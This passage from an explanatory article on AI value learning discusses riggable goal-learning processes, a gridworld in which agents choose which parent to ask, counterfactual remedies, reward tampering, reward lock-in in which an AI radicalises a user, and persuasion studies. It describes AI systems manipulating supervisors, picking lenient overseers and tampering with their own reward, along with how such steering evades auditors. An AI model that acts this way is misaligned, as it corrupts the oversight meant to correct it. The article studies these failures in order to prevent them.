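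The goal has a 50% chance of being a win for White with or without the swap, so the process is unriggable. But after the swap, an agent playing White has the goal that Black should win. Losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent swaps the goals. The process violates Armstrong's stronger condition, because the swap reverses the goal for any given result of the coin flip.

Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. They also prove that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart that predicts the same observations and has the same expected goal after every history, so both lead to the same best behaviour. The counterpart may need a larger set of possible worlds. In the chess example, the set must include worlds where swapping the goals changes how the coin lands.

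The goals in those worlds can also be strange. For the child with independent parents, the paper constructs a matching process with two kinds of world. If both parents would say "banker", the right goal is one and a half times the banking reward minus half the medical one. If they would disagree, it is an equal mixture of the two rewards. A child who hears "banker" from the mother can't tell these two worlds apart, and the average of their goals is the banking reward alone. The algebra works, but these goals don't plausibly describe what the parents want. The theorem is useful for predicting what an unriggable agent will do, but it gives little assurance that the agent is learning anything its supervisors care about.

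### The same mistakes in a gridworld

Armstrong and colleagues then trained simulated agents on a version of the story. An agent moves around a small grid and loses 0.1 points with each step. Money lies one step north and is worth 10 points if the right career is banking. A stethoscope lies one step south and is worth 1 point if the right career is medicine. The father is one step away and the mother is two. The standard agent gives the two careers equal weight until it asks a parent, then adopts the first answer it hears. The researchers treated the mother's opinion as correct and compared the standard agent with one that pursued the career she would name, whether or not it asked her.

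| What the parents would say | What the standard agent does | Its own estimate | Its true reward | Reward of the comparison agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor, and the agent knows it | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor, and the agent knows it | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent answers | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
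| Both the same, but the agent doesn't know which | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the top row, the agent makes a pointless trip because its goal becomes banking only after the mother says so, even though it could predict her answer. In the second row, it avoids a question whose answer it could predict but would find unfavorable. In the third, it asks the father only because he is closer, and when the parents disagree, it ends up with the wrong career. An office assistant might similarly always ask whichever manager replies fastest.

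The researchers built these worlds to expose the failures, so we can't infer from the results how often a practical system would fail like this. But the results show that ordinary reinforcement learning finds such strategies without anyone programming the agent to manipulate people. An agent's own estimate of its success is also poor evidence, since it was far too high in two of the four cases.

### What would have been in the envelope

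The comparison agent used a remedy that Armstrong and colleagues call counterfactual. They explain it with three instructions to a new AI. The first, "Maximise the reward written in this envelope an hour ago", is uninfluenceable because the AI can't change the past. The second refers to what the envelope will contain in an hour, so the AI can write its own reward and put it in. The third refers to what the envelope would have contained in an hour if nobody had switched the AI on. The AI can still put a message in the envelope, but doing so doesn't change what would have been there otherwise.

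The same trick works for any learning process. The designer chooses a default way of behaving, and the right goal in each world is whatever the agent would have learned there by following the default:

P(R | w) = sum over every history h of P(h | default, w) × P(R | h)

In the gridworld, the default was to go straight to the mother. In the office, the default might be to ask the responsible manager on a Monday morning, in neutral words agreed beforehand. An assistant with this goal could still ask a tired manager a leading question on Friday, but it would gain from the reply only if the reply helped predict the answer to the Monday question.

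Making a goal uninfluenceable prevents the system from steering it but doesn't make the goal correct, so the default still has to be a good one. "Do what the father would have said" is just as uninfluenceable, and so are "do the opposite of what the mother would have said" and a goal that ignores everybody.

Armstrong and colleagues also concede that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Designers must therefore settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". This is a serious drawback in value learning, where much of the reason to ask questions is that nobody can settle everything in advance. They suggest looking for compromises that are "almost unriggable" but easier to specify and modify.

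*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses diagrams of cause and effect to study the same problem. It works out when an agent gains by tampering with its reward function or with the information that feeds into it, and describes design principles that together remove both incentives. For a system that asks questions, the path to look for runs from the system's own choices, through the supervisor's answer, to the standard by which the system judges success.

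### Does Bayesian modelling already solve this?

Researchers disagree about whether a properly built Bayesian learner could have these problems. Defenders of the Bayesian approach point out that the designer has to write a model of how a person's values cause what the person says. In any natural model, the values come before the answer, so the system's actions can affect the answer but not the values behind it.

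Such a system has no motive to manipulate anyone with leading questions. If it knows that a leading question will get agreement whatever the manager means, it learns nothing from the agreement. If it doesn't know that the wording matters, it has no reason to prefer that wording. On this view, the child's mistake was to adopt a parent's answer as a goal instead of treating it as evidence.

The table at the start of this section supports this argument, but the argument has a gap. An assistant that treats values as fixed and answers as evidence can still behave as a manipulator would, without the motive, if its model of the manager is wrong. Suppose the manager is tired on Friday evenings and approves requests without much scrutiny, and the assistant's model leaves out tiredness. One of its candidate meanings is that the firm's rule is looser on Fridays. That meaning fits the answers well, so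 the assistant raises its probability and starts saving awkward requests for Friday evening.

The argument also applies only to systems that reason this way. A developer might instead train a language model by rewarding it whenever a user approves the result. If leading questions earn more approval, training can favour them even if the model does not reason about why they work.

Sceptics' deeper objection is that a designer can't point a system at "what the manager really values" without defining it, and practical definitions tend to refer back to what people say or do. Suppose the designer defines a user as wanting home delivery if they would say so when asked. A robot that prefers home delivery then has a reason to make the user say so. The model was supposed to treat the user's values as settled before the robot acts, but this definition makes them depend on what the robot does.

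This objection holds for the many definitions that refer to answers the system can influence, but not for all definitions. The envelope instruction about what would have happened without the AI also refers to something people would write, but the AI can't affect it. The defenders are therefore right that fixed values remove the motive to steer, provided that the model of the supervisor is accurate. But most of the difficulty, as the sceptics say, is in finding a definition that the system can't influence and that still captures what the supervisor cares about.

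### When a fixed value is the wrong one

Fixing the manager's values in advance has another drawback. A manager who has seen a leaked phone list cause trouble may have good reason to change the rule, but an assistant that still followed last year's answer would ignore the change.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a person whose reward function can change over time, partly because of what an AI does. In one example, the AI can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. Bob would rate this at −100 at first, but once it has turned him into a conspiracy theorist, he rates each further showing at +100.

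If the AI adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, then over three or more steps it does best by turning him into a conspiracy theorist. If it uses only his initial ratings, it doesn't convert him. But if Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the AI arrived, using only his initial ratings leads it to feed him conspiracy theories forever, even if he would otherwise have lost interest. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in".

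"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight ways to decide which of a person's changing preferences should count. All eight have flaws. Some encourage influence that people wouldn't want, while others are so cautious that the AI may do nothing in many situations. The paper also points out that the same mathematical model can describe both unwanted influence and influence that seems plainly good, such as talking someone into a hobby they would come to love. An assistant therefore can't determine from the mathematics alone whether it has corrupted a manager's judgment or helped the manager improve it. Someone has to decide in advance which kinds of influence are acceptable.

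### How far can a conversation move an answer?

These arguments matter more in practice because AI systems can change what people say a good deal, as Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. People in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. AI moved their ratings by about 14 points more than a chat about something non-political did, while elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them by about 8 points more.

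The AI's advantage seems to come from the quantity of information it provided. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to messages of human length at human speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive.

Among people the researchers reached again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. If the assistant argues with the manager for a quarter of an hour, then asks its question and stores the answer, the manager may later stop holding the opinion it recorded. Asking again some weeks later, without the argument, would be an easy way to check.

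But AI persuasion had much less effect in a study of everyday use. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for ordinary tasks. For some, the chatbot covertly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for one openly persuasive conversation. The researchers estimated that these effects amounted to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no vote, though the 1-point effect could easily have been due to chance.

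One reason is that the chatbot had few chances to make its argument. Four in ten people in the stealth group never saw it mention basic income, although the researchers added features to encourage economic topics. Even for people who received the argument, the estimated effect was only 0.068. Users also rated the stealth chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

The shortage of openings to persuade is less reassuring when a system asks questions, because it can create an opening by asking one. The office assistant can raise the subject of confidential files at any time. However, a short question contains few claims, and people seem to be persuaded mostly by claims. Designers could limit the claims in a question by having the assistant ask before it argues and present any background facts separately.

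Neither experiment tested whether questions can steer answers. The closest evidence comes from a 2025 paper by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* compared persuasion strategies for language models, including deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out a person's views before making a case. Deep canvassing worked significantly worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could, while a strategy built on facts and evidence worked best. In the 2026 experiments, human persuaders who relied mainly on stories, values or open questions did no better than those who relied on information. So questions appear to be a weak way to change someone's mind about a policy. But the people being persuaded already had a view on the policy, and a manager who has never thought about merger memos may be easier to influence.

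Conversations with an AI can also change what people say without a matching change in what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found no correlation between the effects of AI conversations on attitudes and on behaviour across 15 combinations of model and conversation type. If the assistant persuades a manager to call the phone list harmless, the manager may still be furious when it goes out.

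More importantly, a system can steer its goal without persuading anybody. The child got the answer it preferred by choosing which parent to ask, without changing either parent's mind. None of these experiments both gave a system a stake in the answer and let it choose whom to ask, how and when, so they can't show how often this would happen. Such steering would also be harder to detect than persuasion. Velez and colleagues point out that outside auditors could detect covert persuasion because it has to appear in what the chatbot says. But if the assistant picks the lenient manager whenever a client is waiting, each of its questions may look fair. To notice the pattern, the firm would have to compare whom the assistant asks when permission would let it finish a task with whom it asks when nothing depends on the answer.
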